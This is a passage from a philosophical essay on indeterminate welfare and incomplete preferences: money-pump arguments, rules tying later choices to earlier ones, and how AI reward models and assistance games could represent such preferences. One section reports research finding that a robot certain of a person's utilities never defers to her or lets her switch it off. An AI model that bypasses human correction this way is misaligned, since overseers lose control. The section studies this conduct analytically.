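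One of the pumps in Gustafsson's book helps to explain why. Suppose someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. She holds X, and a trader offers her first X−, then Y, then Z, stopping when she accepts. At the last offer she would take Z over X, so at the second she is choosing between Y and Z, and would take Y. The first offer is therefore a choice between X− and Y. If X− is only slightly worse than X, she prefers it to Y, so she takes X− when she could have kept X. Suppose instead that she has a gap between Z and X. Her preferences are still not transitive, but she might keep X at the last offer, so nothing forces her to end up with X−. If her preferences are indeterminate but complete, no sharpening contains such a gap, so any failure of transitivity takes a form that some pump can exploit.

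The pump that works may differ from one sharpening to another. Suppose that on one sharpening she prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and that on another all three preferences are reversed. She has no determinate preference between any two of the outcomes, so a trader who offers her Z for X can't count on her to accept. Gustafsson describes a lottery pump that avoids this problem for one cycle, and adding a second swap makes it work for both. The chooser holds a free ticket that gives her an equal chance of X, Y or Z. The trader offers to leave her alone for a small fee. If she refuses, the draw takes place, and he then offers her a swap for twice the fee. If she refuses that, he offers her a second swap at the same price.

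| She draws | First swap offered | Second swap offered |
|---|---|---|
| X | Z | Y |
| Y | X | Z |
| Z | Y | X |

Suppose she draws X and the fees are too small to change how she ranks the outcomes. On the first cycle, she would turn down Y if she reached the second swap, so at the first swap she is choosing between Z and X, and she takes Z. On the reversed cycle, she would accept Y at the second swap, so at the first she is choosing between Z and Y, and she again takes Z. The other two draws work the same way, so on both sharpenings she always accepts the first swap. If she refuses to pay at the start, she ends with equal chances of X, Y and Z, minus the double fee. Paying the single fee gives her the same chances for less, so she pays it, although she could have kept the ticket for nothing.

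She might object that on the first cycle every swap brings her something she prefers to what she drew. Refusing the fee then looks better than paying it if she compares the two state by state. Gustafsson points out that judging such gambles by their chances conflicts with judging them state by state when preferences are circular. He finds both ways of judging plausible in these cases, so he counts the conflict as a reason against the preferences.

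Preferences among the four lives never form a cycle. Each weight gives every life a single score, so the preferences that match that weight are complete and transitive.

### Whether the chooser has any gaps

If the chooser's preferences follow the weights, they are complete, because every weight yields a ranking of A and B. It is still indeterminate which ranking is hers.

But people who accept the vagueness view of betterness need not have preferences like these. Someone who prefers one life to another only when it is determinately better has gaps in her preferences, even if betterness has none. She therefore violates completeness, and Gustafsson's money pumps are meant to exploit such violations.

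It may be hard to tell whether someone has a gap in her preferences or whether her preferences are vague. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options in one's mind when comparing them. People don't need a stored ranking of every pair, just as a calculator doesn't need a stored list of sums. So someone who has never compared two lives need not have a gap between them. If she compares A with B and neither comes out at least as high as the other, she has a gap. If it is instead vague which ranking she is disposed to make, she would probably feel just as torn.

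The Precaution pump can't force someone whose preferences follow the weights to pay. The precaution applies at the third offer only if she doesn't prefer A to B−, which is true for weights up to about 0.475. It applies at the first offer only if she doesn't prefer B to A−−, which is true for weights from about 0.55. No weight meets both conditions. If she uses the same weight throughout, then whatever it is, she declines the first offer and ends with A or B, so accepting A− is determinately a mistake.

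She can still lose if she can use a different weight for each choice. In the Single-Souring pump, she can give up A for B because B is better at a weight of 0.3, expecting to keep it, and then give up B for A− because A− is better at 0.7. In the Precaution pump, she might expect to use a low weight later and end with B. At a weight of 0.7, A− scores 6.86 and B only 4.8, so she could reasonably pay to stop herself from giving up A. She doesn't have to pay, since declining the first offer is better at 0.3. She can be sure of avoiding both losses if she uses the same weight for later choices as for her first, but completeness doesn't require that.

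## Rules that tie later choices to earlier ones

Someone who has given up B for A can avoid ending with B− by letting her first choice limit her second. She could do this by giving enjoyment the same weight both times, but it is not obvious why a past choice should constrain her. Philosophers have suggested several things that might carry over from one choice to the next, including an intention, a plan, or just the memory of what she turned down.

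### Intentions, commitments and preferences

Broome's first answer, from 2001, was psychological. When a person chooses A, she forms an intention to live that life, and intentions usually last until people fulfil them. If someone then offers her B−, her intention will probably lead her to refuse. By 2013 Broome thought that rationality supports this tendency, because it is irrational to drop an intention without thinking about it. So if she takes B− on impulse, she makes a mistake at that point. But people may rationally reconsider an intention, so the rule still allows her to switch to B− after thinking again.

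Chang would give the first choice more force, because she thinks people can create reasons for themselves by making commitments. If the chooser commits herself to A, that life becomes more valuable for her. At a weight of 0.3, A scores 2.06 points less than B− and 2.4 less than B, so a commitment worth 2.1 points would make A determinately better than B−, and one worth 2.5 points would make it determinately better than B too.

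Broome applies Chang's idea to Sartre's student and finds that it solves only part of the puzzle. A weaker commitment leaves A and B− incommensurate, and the same loss is still possible with the new values. Chang accepts that people sometimes "drift" into an option without committing to it, and someone who drifts into A gains no new reason to refuse B−. Broome finds it implausible that drifting is irrational, because people can rationally choose an option without thinking it better than the alternative.

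Rabinowicz's ban on circular preferences would also lead someone who prefers A to B to refuse B−. Broome argues that the ban can't be derived from the fact that "better than" has no cycles. If people may prefer one thing to another only when it is better, cycles are impermissible, but she isn't permitted to prefer A to B or B to A, so her preferences can't guide her choice between them. If people may prefer anything that isn't worse, she may prefer A to B, B to B−, and B− to A, which is a cycle. Rabinowicz couldn't use this derivation in any case, because he defines "better" in terms of permissible preferences.

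### Narrowing the range of weights

On the vagueness view, a choice can limit later ones by ruling out some sharpenings. Williams thinks that people should resolve indeterminacy arbitrarily and then keep to the result. He starts from a case in which Alpha can end up worse off by applying Caprice or Randomize to each choice separately. She has invested $100 for Omega, and a broker offers to return half if she cancels the contract. If she is Omega, cancelling is worth 5 and keeping the contract is worth 100. If she isn't, cancelling is worth −95 and keeping the contract is worth −100. Caprice allowed her to invest and now allows her to cancel, but if she does both, she is 5 units worse off on each sharpening than if she had spent the money on a party. If she decides at random each time, with even chances, she has a one in four chance of doing both.

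Weatherson's own version of Caprice avoids the loss by applying to whole series of choices. A series is permissible only if it is best on at least one sharpening. This rules out investing and then cancelling, as well as ending with B−, since B was available and is better on every weight. But to follow the rule, a person would need a plan covering every offer she might ever receive. Williams thinks telling people to adopt such a plan is as useless as telling a poor darts player to hit the bullseye.

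He proposes a procedure that works one choice at a time:

1. List all the acceptable sharpenings.
2. Choose an option that is best on at least one sharpening on the list.
3. Delete every sharpening on which that option was not best.
4. Use what remains of the list for the next choice.

Suppose someone starts with all the weights from 0.3 to 0.7 and makes four choices between pairs of lives.

| Choice | The two lives tie at | She takes | Weights left |
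|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.5 | A | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| A or B− | 0.475 | A | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| A or (6.5, 6.5) | 0.583 | (6.5, 6.5) | 0.5 to 0.583 |
| (6.5, 6.5) or (8, 4.6) | 0.559 | (8, 4.6) | 0.559 to 0.583 |

Her first choice rules out every weight on which B− is better than A, so she has to keep A the second time. In the third and fourth choices she may take either life, but each choice narrows the range of weights further. By the end, only about 6 per cent of the original weights remain.

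Randomize now uses the current list at each step. If all the weights count equally, she has a 1 in 2 chance of taking A at first and no chance of then taking B−. Her chances of the next two results in the table are 5 in 12 and 5 in 17. Multiplying 1/2, 5/12 and 5/17 gives about 6 per cent, which is also the chance that a weight drawn at random at the start would fall in the final range. In general, the procedure gives the same chances as drawing one sharpening at the start and keeping to it, but she never has to settle on one.

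Williams finds some support for the procedure in how people classify borderline colours. Suppose there are 99 patches running from nearly red to nearly not red, and 100 acceptable places to draw the line. Someone who sees only the 91st patch should call it red 9 per cent of the time. Someone who has already called the first 90 red has ruled out all but 10 of the places for the line, and should call it red 90 per cent of the time. This fits the pressure people feel to go on saying "red". But after they switch, they often go back and call the last few patches they had called red "not red" as well, which the procedure doesn't allow.

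### Whether choosing changes the chooser's mind

Elga found a case in which the procedure seems to give the wrong result. Alpha can invest now, refuse now, or take a few dollars and decide in five minutes. Waiting keeps both options open and leaves her slightly richer whatever she then does. But if she expects to decide at random, waiting has the same values as the coin toss that Williams rejects. Waiting is then best on neither sharpening, so the procedure forbids it.

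Williams agrees that she should wait and offers two main ways to get this result. One is to list the complete plan recommended on each sharpening and to check only her next step against the plans still on the list. Every plan starts with waiting, so she waits. The list only keeps track of plans, so Alpha is as undecided as ever about whether she is Omega, but she acts consistently. The drawback is that her present beliefs and desires about the options in front of her no longer fully explain what she does.

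The other way is to say that Alpha makes up her mind when she acts. It is indeterminate what rationality requires of her. On the sharpening where she is Omega, rationality will require her to invest five minutes from now, so she can expect to do that, and waiting is worth 101. On the other sharpening she can expect to refuse, and waiting is worth −89. Waiting is now better on both sharpenings. Once she has acted, she assumes that she acted rationally and drops the sharpenings that imply otherwise. Williams is attracted to this view but doesn't want his theory to depend on it, since it implies that people form beliefs on a basis they know to be arbitrary.

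The same view explains why he distinguishes choosing at random from following a coin toss. Someone who follows a coin toss is trying to stay neutral and deletes nothing from the list. If she invests because of the toss, she may still be tempted to cancel later.

### Following a plan

Resolute choice is the policy of adopting a plan for a series of choices and then carrying it out, even if one would have chosen differently without the plan. It is a common reply to money-pump arguments. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions and rejects them all as replies.

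| Version | What happens once she has a plan | Gustafsson's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-Preferential | She follows it even when she prefers not to | It is irrational to choose against one's overall preference |
| Revision | She comes to prefer each step of it | If she must change her preferences to avoid a loss, the old ones still seem irrational |
| Constraint | She can no longer depart from it | People can depart from their plans, and binding oneself would be an extra option |
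| Second-Order | She also has a preference for being steadfast | That preference already belongs among her overall preferences |
| Fine-Grained | She cares whether an outcome keeps to the plan | It is irrational to care about a past plan for its own sake |
| Conservative | She follows it unless she prefers not to | Departing from it isn't irrational when she has no preference either way |

People with circular preferences need one of the stronger versions, because at some point they will prefer to abandon the plan. If someone who is torn between A and B− plans to trade B for A and stop there, she will not prefer to abandon that plan, so the Conservative version is enough to make her refuse B−.

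Gustafsson objects that this version can't explain what would be wrong with taking B−. When the chooser made her plan, she presumably rejected the plan that ends with B− only because another plan ended with B. That reason no longer applies now that B is gone. Gustafsson credits the Conservative version to Rabinowicz, but finds it unclear whether Rabinowicz thinks that breaking the plan would be irrational. Rabinowicz emphasizes that it is rational to expect to keep to the plan. That weaker claim may be enough when she decides whether to give up B, because it lets her predict that she will stop at A, but it doesn't give her a reason to stop at A once she gets there.

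### Not settling for less than a declined option

*There are no coherence theorems* proposes a simpler policy, under which a person never chooses an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Someone who turned down B in favour of A will therefore refuse B−. She doesn't need a weight, a commitment or a preference between A and B to follow the policy. It never requires her to act against a preference, because it applies only when her preferences leave the choice open.

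Under this policy, she can refuse B− without preferring A to it, so the gap in her preferences remains. She refuses B− only because she once turned down B. If B had never been available, she might have taken B−, whereas someone who preferred A to B− would refuse it in either case.

The policy depends only on past choices, and that isn't always enough. Suppose she starts with B− and can get B only by first swapping B− for A and then A for B. The cautious rule of trading only for something determinately better protects her from losing what she has, but it makes her refuse A, which is incommensurate with B−. She then keeps B− when she could have had B, a determinate gain. This is called a single-sweetening case because the trades lead to an improved version of what she started with.

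In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue from such failures that incomplete preferences lead to inferior results, and that an agent with incomplete preferences can do strictly better, even by its original preferences, by committing itself to more complete ones. Wentworth had previously thought nothing was wrong with an agent that refuses to trade mushroom pizza for anchovy or anchovy for mushroom.

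Someone who knows which offers are coming can achieve the same gain by planning, without forming a new preference. Besides the first policy, she can adopt a policy of not settling for anything worse than what she could still reach. Starting from B−, she then has to accept A. After that, she may keep A or go on to B, and her preferences between the two remain as incomplete as before.

If she isn't sure that the second offer will come, refusing the first may not be a mistake. Suppose there is an even chance that she can swap A for B. A plan to accept both offers then averages 6 at every weight. At a weight of 0.3, B− scores 6.86, so keeping it isn't determinately worse than the plan. She may miss a chance to get B, but she couldn't have counted on that chance.

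A rule called dynamic strong maximality makes the two policies exact. At each point, the chooser looks at the plans she can still carry out and discards any that is worse than another, along with any she regards as exactly as good as a discarded one. From the remaining plans, she also removes any that she would have discarded at an earlier point, if she would have kept another of the remaining plans at that point. She may follow any plan that is left. At the start of the sequence from B to B−, she discards the plan that ends with B− because another plan ends with B, which is better. After she has swapped B for A, neither A nor B− is worse than the other, but she keeps A because she had discarded the plan that ends with B− and not the one that ends with A.

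A person who follows this rule provably never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. When she knows all the offers in advance, the proof assumes only that the number of plans is finite and that her preferences contain no cycle in which she likes each option at least as much as the next and strictly prefers one of them to the next. The main idea is that an acceptable plan remains available as long as she follows it, and the rule stops her from switching to a plan that was unacceptable at the start.

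The result extends to cases with chance events if she has precise probabilities, values each plan by its expected value on every acceptable utility function, and keeps the same preferences among the remaining plans as events unfold. If she simply picks the best plan available at the time, the probability of an event also must not depend on what she plans to do after it. This last condition is unnecessary if she works backwards from her final choices.

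The rule also prevents her from refusing a sure gain. In the example of the two changes to M, the possible results are (5, 5), (6.5, 4), (4, 6.5) and (5.5, 5.5). Staying at (5, 5) is determinately worse than accepting both changes and getting (5.5, 5.5), so if she declines more enjoyment, she has to accept more achievement. Williams's procedure gives the same result, because declining more enjoyment deletes every weight above 0.4, and more achievement is an improvement on all the weights that remain.

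### Sunk costs and second thoughts

The proof shows that someone can keep the gaps in her preferences and avoid these losses. It doesn't show that rationality requires her to follow the rule. Gustafsson would say that once she has lost the chance to have B, it shouldn't affect her choice, because on his principle of Decision-Tree Separability only the options she can still reach matter. It would be odd for her to refuse B−, a life she can still have, because she could once have had B.

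The economist Mark Machina gives an example in which the past does seem to matter. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and doesn't mind which child gets it. She tosses a coin, Abigail wins, and the mother now prefers to give Abigail the treat. Gustafsson answers that fairness changes the outcome, because getting a treat after a fair toss is different from getting it without one. The example therefore gives little support to someone who refuses B−, since that life contains the same enjoyment and achievement whether or not B was once available.

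A better reply is that sunk-cost reasoning is usually foolish because it leads people to give up something they prefer. A person who sits through a bad film because she paid for the ticket would prefer to do something else, but someone who keeps A instead of taking B− does not prefer B− to A. Following the rule is therefore reasonable, but this does not explain what would be irrational about breaking it.

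The rules also require different choices from people who seem to have the same options and values. Suppose one person chose A over B, and another got A without choosing it. If both are now offered B−, the first must refuse it and the second may accept. Defenders of Williams's stronger view can deny that the two have the same values, since the first has decided how much enjoyment matters. On the bookkeeping view, or under the policy on declined options, the two differ only in their history, which Gustafsson would count as irrelevant.

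Regret raises a harder problem, since on Broome's view someone who regrets choosing M over A may reasonably swap M for A−. Williams's procedure forbids the swap because A− beats M only on weights that she has deleted. The policy on declined options forbids it because A− is worse than A. Both rules must forbid it to prevent the original loss. Whether she goes from A to M to A− or from B to A to B−, she gives up a life for an incommensurate one and then takes a worse version of the first. A rule could treat the two cases differently only by counting how many weights favour each swap, and the result would then depend on how one measures the range of weights.

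Following these rules also requires memory. A person who forgets that she turned down B may accept B− despite her policy on declined options. She has less to remember under Williams's procedure when scores change at a steady rate with the weight. She then needs only the two ends of a range, rather than the options she declined, because the weights on which a life is best always form a single range.

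### Trammelling

Each choice made under such rules may limit the next, until the person acts as if one sharpening were correct and loses the freedom that indeterminacy seemed to give her. Writers on incomplete preferences call this trammelling.

Under Williams's procedure this effect is intended, and it extends to options unrelated to the original choice. Suppose that someone who chose A over B must now choose between new lives at (7.2, 5) and (5, 7). The two were incommensurate on the full range of weights, but on the weights left after choosing A, from 0.5 upwards, (7.2, 5) scores at least 6.1 and (5, 7) at most 6. She must therefore take (7.2, 5). For a person who began with the same standards but chose B, (5, 7) is better on about 88 per cent of the remaining weights. That person may take either life, but will probably take (5, 7) if she follows Randomize. If the two people chose between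 A and B at random, a random event now limits how each may weigh enjoyment against achievement.

The policy on declined options has a narrower effect. Neither new life is determinately worse than B, so someone who turned down B may still take either. If she knows the whole series of offers in advance, dynamic strong maximality restricts her later choices only by holding her to what was acceptable at the start. Unexpected offers can restrict her further only if they bring results that weren't already available. Even then, if there are no chance events, her preferences are transitive, and the options divide into groups whose members she can compare only with one another, at least one option from each group always remains open to her. The four lives form three such groups: A, B with B−, and M.

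That guarantee requires comparability to be transitive. If we add the life C at (2, 2), she can compare C with A and C with B, but still not A with B. The options then no longer divide into separate groups of comparable options, so the proof doesn't apply. Since almost any realistic set of lives includes one that is worse than all the others, the guarantee in this form will rarely hold for choices about welfare.

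Critics also question whether it matters that several plans were permissible at the start. Once the chooser is following one of them, she may behave just like someone with complete preferences. If she faces the same opening choice again with no record of the first, someone who prefers A to B will choose A every time, while someone who merely settled on A may choose B. But a chooser who has one long series of choices and remembers all of it may never face the opening choice afresh, so her behaviour may never reveal whether she preferred A or merely settled on it.

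## Representing indeterminate welfare in an AI system

Every rule for choosing needs a set of sharpenings. The example of the four lives stipulates this set as the range of weights from 0.3 to 0.7. An AI system would have to learn the set, usually from people's choices. But people who have to choose between A and B will pick one whether or not they think it is better.

### What a 50 per cent choice rate can mean

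Developers who want a language model to reflect human preferences usually show people two of its answers at a time and ask which is better. They then train a reward model to predict these choices by scoring each answer, and use the scores to adjust the language model (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, 2025). People generally have to pick one answer and can't report that the two are incomparable.

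A common way to turn choices into scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x) is the score, or reward, of option x, the probability that someone chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(x) − r(y))))

The number β measures how reliably people choose the option with the higher score. When the two scores are equal, people choose each option with probability one half, whatever β is.

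If people choose A over B half the time, the formula gives A and B equal scores, even though the lives may not be equally good. Half the people may firmly prefer A and the other half B. People may be choosing so carelessly that a small difference in value hardly affects their choices. Or it may be indeterminate for each person which life is better, so each picks arbitrarily. Asking the same people again, and offering them the soured life B−, would help distinguish these explanations.

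| Explanation | Same person chooses again between A and B | A or B− | B or B− |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are equally good | May switch | Nearly always A | Nearly always B |
| People disagree | Same answer | Still split between people | Nearly always B |
| People choose carelessly | May switch | A slightly more often | B slightly more often |
| It is indeterminate which is better | May switch | Still close to half | Nearly always B |

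No set of Bradley-Terry scores fits the last row. If A and B have equal scores, they must beat B− equally often. But someone who picks a weight between 0.3 and 0.7 at random for each choice will choose A over B− about 56 per cent of the time and B over B− every time. A developer who looks only at the fitted scores won't notice the mismatch.

These questions can still mislead. Someone who is torn between A and B but always settles such choices in favour of enjoyment will pick A every time and seem to prefer it. Letting her say "I can't choose" would help, but she might also say this when the options are too close for her to tell apart. A larger souring can rule out that explanation. If she notices any loss of half a point between two versions of the same life, poor discrimination can't explain why she remains torn between A and B after B loses more than a full point. With the weights from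 0.3 to 0.7, she would still be torn if B lost two units of each good, because the resulting life, (1, 7), still scores higher than A at a weight of 0.3 (5.2 against 4.8).

### Forced choices and apparent irrationality

Benavoli and colleagues study how forced choices affect a robot whose only aim is to satisfy a person's preferences, which it must learn from her choices. In this "assistance game", the robot considers replacing the status quo with a new option. It can make the change immediately, do nothing, or defer to the person, who can then allow the change or switch the robot off.

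Suppose first that the person has a single utility function. If she always picks the better option, the robot can do no better on average than defer to her. If she sometimes makes mistakes and the robot is certain of her utilities, it does better by choosing for her, so it never defers. If she sometimes makes mistakes and the robot is uncertain of her utilities, the best action depends on how large her errors and the robot's uncertainty are. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that kept a single best estimate of the person's utilities never deferred, while robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did.

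Now suppose that she has two utility functions, such as one for enjoyment and one for achievement, and has to choose between options that are incomparable for her. Benavoli and colleagues assume that she weighs the two utilities against each other, but that the weight varies a little from one choice to the next. Let t be her usual weight on the first utility and τ the standard deviation of the weight. If x leads y by d₁ on the first utility and by d₂ on the second, she chooses x with a probability of about

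Φ( (t·d₁ + (1−t)·d₂) / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. With a usual weight of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, she chooses A over B half the time and A over B− about 60 per cent of the time. She chooses B over B− practically every time, although B's average lead over B− is 0.3, the same as A's.

The formula has the same form as one for a person who has a single utility function and misjudges options at random, except that the amount of error differs between pairs of options. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will therefore treat her as "boundedly rational", the paper's term, even though she is fully rational. By the earlier result, if the robot is also certain of her utilities, it will never defer to her.

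This conclusion holds only if the robot is certain, so forced choices alone don't make a robot avoid supervision. It is also debatable whether she is fully rational. Benavoli and colleagues count her as rational because she never chooses an option that is worse on both utilities. But someone who weights the utilities anew for each choice can give up B for A and then A for B−, and Williams would say she has gone wrong.

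They address this by letting her report that options are incomparable, and by giving the robot a payoff with a separate number for each utility. If the robot defers, it gets the new option's payoff if she finds that option better, and the status quo's payoff otherwise. Roughly, one payoff dominates another when it is better on every utility. The paper proves that if she is rational, no other action dominates deferring, whether or not the robot is certain of her utilities. If she makes mistakes and the robot is certain of her utilities, some other action always dominates deferring.

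This is a weaker guarantee than the one for a single utility function, where deferring to a rational person is always at least as good as any other option. Suppose she has life B and the robot could move her to A. If the robot defers, she keeps B, because A isn't better, and the payoff is (3, 9). If it moves her without asking, the payoff is (9, 3). Neither payoff dominates the other, so the theorem allows deferring but doesn't require it. Benavoli and colleagues have the robot take no action when its options are incomparable, but this rule doesn't follow from dominance.

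They also show that a system can learn several utility functions from choices in which people may keep more than one option. From 100 simulated choices among 60 options, their method recovered both functions that had produced the choices. It recovered them only up to changes of scale that leave the choices the same, so we can't tell from the result how a gain on one function compares in size with a gain on the other.

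### Letting people report that they are torn

People seem to be torn quite often. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, analysed interviews in which 20 people each made three choices about which of two patients should get a kidney. Eighteen showed signs of indecision at least once, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was hard, and eight did so in at least two choices.

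"Internal pluralism" is the idea that one person judges by several priorities, each of which has authority for her. Flanigan and Si's model adds up the weighted evidence for each option separately. If the sum of the two totals is below a certain threshold, the person is indifferent, because little is at stake. If the sum is large enough but the totals differ by less than a fraction c of it, she is in conflict. Otherwise she has a definite preference. The Bradley-Terry formula is a special case in which that threshold and c are both zero and each priority can judge a decision without reference to other decisions.

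With equal weights on enjoyment and achievement, there are 3 points of evidence for A and 3 for B, which is a conflict. Between lives at (5, 5) and (5.1, 4.9), there are only 0.05 points of evidence each way, so she is indifferent.

The model gives each person one true set of weights, so its conflicts are not indeterminacy in the supervaluationist sense. But leaving aside the threshold for indifference, equal weights and a c of 0.4 give exactly the same verdicts as a range of weights from 0.3 to 0.7. When c is 0.4, the evidence for a life must be at least seven thirds of the evidence against it, which is the same as requiring the life to stay ahead when the weight moves to 0.3 or 0.7. A system that learns c therefore learns the width of the range.

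Flanigan and Si simulated people who have to choose even when they are torn, and a learner that fits a Bradley-Terry model to their choices. Each decision was among five candidates with five features, and the people settled hard choices in one of three ways. The table gives the loss from following the learned weights, as a share of the utility at stake.

| How people choose when torn | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
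|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the most important priority that favours either option | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Forcing people to choose did little harm in typical decisions but a lot in a few. Letting them report indecision also made learning faster. With both thresholds at 0.4, a learner that used undecided answers had a total error in the weights of 0.014 after 100 questions, out of a possible 2. The error was 0.34 for a learner that discarded undecided answers, and 0.16 for a Bradley-Terry learner even when everyone chose exactly as the formula predicts. An undecided answer is informative because it shows that the considerations on each side nearly balance. A learner that also had to work out the thresholds did about as well as one that knew them.

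The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some random noise. As the paper acknowledges, real people might say they are undecided to avoid the effort of thinking.

Whether people distinguished conflict from indifference made almost no difference to the speed of learning. A system that promotes welfare still needs the distinction, because a small improvement to one option should settle a tie but often won't settle a conflict. In 1967 and 1970, statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow ties. Flanigan and Si cite work from 2024 that applied such an extension to language models and found that ignoring ties made learning worse. But these extensions treat a tie as a sign that two scores are close, so they would wrongly score A and B as close for someone who is torn between them.

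Some choices are hard because the question leaves out information that the answer depends on. Suppose someone wants Ann and Ben to get one each of two equally good prizes. If a survey asks her who should get the first prize, her answer depends on who will get the second, so she may well pick either. Flanigan and Si prove that choices about single decisions can fail to reveal such a priority. If she also slightly favours her sister Ann, a rule learned from her choices will give Ann both prizes. Asking her to compare whole distributions would avoid this mistake. Flanigan and Si also suggest first asking people to describe their priorities in words, then using their choices to work out the weights.

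### Whether language models notice missing answers

A language model could interpret such descriptions or answer surveys in people's place. This would defeat the purpose if the model supplied a ranking that nobody had given it. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tests whether four models detect when stated preferences don't determine an answer.

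In one task, the models were given a person's ranking of 50 items and had to predict which of two bundles she would prefer. The ranking determines the answer only if each item in one bundle can be matched with a different item in the other that she likes at least as much. For example, it doesn't determine whether she would prefer her first and fortieth choices to her tenth and eleventh.

| Model | Correct when the ranking settles it | Correct when it doesn't | Went by the highest-ranked item when it doesn't |
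|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 17% | 83% |

All four models favoured the bundle with the highest-ranked item even when it contained nothing else and the other bundle had more than 20 items. They rarely mentioned that this was an assumption. Letting them write code didn't help, because they built the same assumption into their programs.

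In another task, the models received a list of pairwise comparisons and had to say whether the person preferred one item to another. The answer follows only if a chain of comparisons connects the two. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 could answer freely, it almost never recognized when no chain existed. Adding a multiple-choice option for "not enough information" made all four models nearly perfect on unconnected pairs. But Claude then overused the option, and its accuracy on connected pairs fell from 100 to 33 per cent. Similarly, when models had to match people with partners or objects and could reply that no acceptable matching existed, they often did so for problems that had one.

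These tests concern missing information rather than indeterminacy. The person may well have a definite preference between the bundles, even though her ranking doesn't reveal it. The four models also date from 2025, and stronger ones are now available, so the error rates may be out of date. A system doesn't need a language model to look up a comparison, since an ordinary search program can check for a chain exactly.

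### Ways of storing the set

Once a system has learned what it can about people's standards, it has to store the result in some form.

| What the system stores | For the lives | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| A set of weights | 0.3 to 0.7 on enjoyment | Any good not on the list, and exchange rates that change with the amounts |
| A set of reward functions | Several ways of scoring whole lives | Sharpenings between the ones on the list |
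| A partial order | B is better than B−, and no other pair is ranked | The sizes of differences, and whether an option is best on any sharpening |
| One averaged reward | A and B 6, B− 5.7, M 5 | The indeterminacy itself |

A set of weights is the easiest form to inspect, but it requires a complete list of what makes a life good. A set of reward functions doesn't require that list, and its exchange rates can vary. But if the system stores enjoyment and achievement as two separate rewards, as in the assistance game, it in effect allows every weight from 0 to 1. It then can't rank A above the life at (3, 4), although A is better on every weight from 0.3 to 0.7. Storing each life's scores at 0.3 and 0.7 fixes this, because a life that scores higher than another at both weights also scores higher at every weight in between. However, these two scores don't directly show which lives are best on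 some weight in the range, since a life at (6.5, 6.5) is best at 0.5 but not at 0.3 or 0.7.

A partial order records only which options are determinately better than which others. This is enough to apply maximality but not E-admissibility. The partial order ranks no pair among A, B and M, and it would still rank none if (6.5, 6.5) replaced M, although M is never best and (6.5, 6.5) sometimes is. It also doesn't include the fact that the toss between A and B is better than M, unless the system stores comparisons between gambles too.

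A single averaged reward is the simplest form to use, but it loses the most information. A system that stores only averages has no record that A and B− are incommensurate. Any of the other forms is safer to store, because a system can later calculate an average from a set of weights but can't recover the weights from the average.

### Who fixes the limits

The limits of the set can decide a comparison, as they do between A and M.

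One could try to infer the limits from what people accept. *Ethics2vec* (Bontempi, 2025) assumes that an automatic system's behaviour minimizes a weighted sum of costs, and works out the weights from that behaviour. For a car that has to decide whether to brake, one can estimate how the rates of needless and necessary braking would change if it braked slightly more readily, and use these estimates to work out how the car trades needless stops against collisions. Bontempi argues that a person who accepts the car's driving implicitly accepts that trade-off.

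That inference is too strong if her standards are indeterminate. She may accept the car's driving only because it isn't determinately worse than the alternatives. Likewise, if she accepts A when B is available, this suggests at most that some acceptable weight is 0.5 or higher. It doesn't show how low the acceptable weights go.

Comparing A with a series of middling lives would reveal more. If she finds A clearly better than a life at (4.7, 4.7) but is torn between A and one at (4.9, 4.9), her lowest acceptable weight is between about 0.28 and 0.32. Similar comparisons with B would locate her highest acceptable weight. But "clearly better" is vague too, so she may have no definite answer near the limit, and a designer who needs an exact number will have to choose one.

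Designers also have to decide whose answers count. If they pool answers from people who each give a precise weight, but not the same one, the resulting range reflects disagreement, not indeterminacy. Using that range for any one person would leave open comparisons that she has settled. Thoma requires economists who make a welfare ranking precise to do so openly and under democratic control. That requirement seems just as reasonable for setting the limits of a range.

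A system could store its uncertainty about the limits of the range of acceptable weights separately from the range itself. In a related reply to critics who think that AI systems should reason with sets of probabilities, Benavoli and colleagues argue that a system can use ordinary, precise probabilities to learn incomplete preferences. With more answers, the system might become confident that the lowest acceptable weight is close to 0.3. But if welfare really is indeterminate, more answers should not shrink the 0.3–0.7 range to a single weight.

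## Which rules an AI system promoting welfare could follow

A person torn between two lives can put off the decision, but a designer has to settle in advance what a system will do when it is indeterminate which option is better. Six tests help to compare the rules as designs:

1. A computer can apply the rule in a reasonable time.
2. The rule always yields an action.
3. It never picks an option that is determinately worse than another available one.
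4. It avoids determinate losses over a sequence of choices.
5. It doesn't hide a value judgement in the way it breaks ties.
6. It behaves acceptably when the options include lives unlike any that the designers considered when they fixed the sharpenings.

### Computing the filters

Suppose life x contains an amount xᵢ of each good i, and good i has weight wᵢ. The acceptable weights add up to 1, and each lies between limits such as 0.3 and 0.7. A computer can then use linear programming, a standard method for finding the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum within such limits.

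To check whether a rival y rules out x under maximality, the computer finds

max Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ), over all acceptable weights

If the result is negative, y is better at every weight. When x is M and y is A, the sum is 2 − 6w, which is 0.2 when w is 0.3, so M remains an option. When x is B− and y is B, the highest value is −0.26, so B− is ruled out. Comparing n options with one another takes at most n² − n of these programs.

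For E-admissibility, the computer looks for a single set of weights that meets all these conditions together:

Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ) ≥ 0, for every rival y

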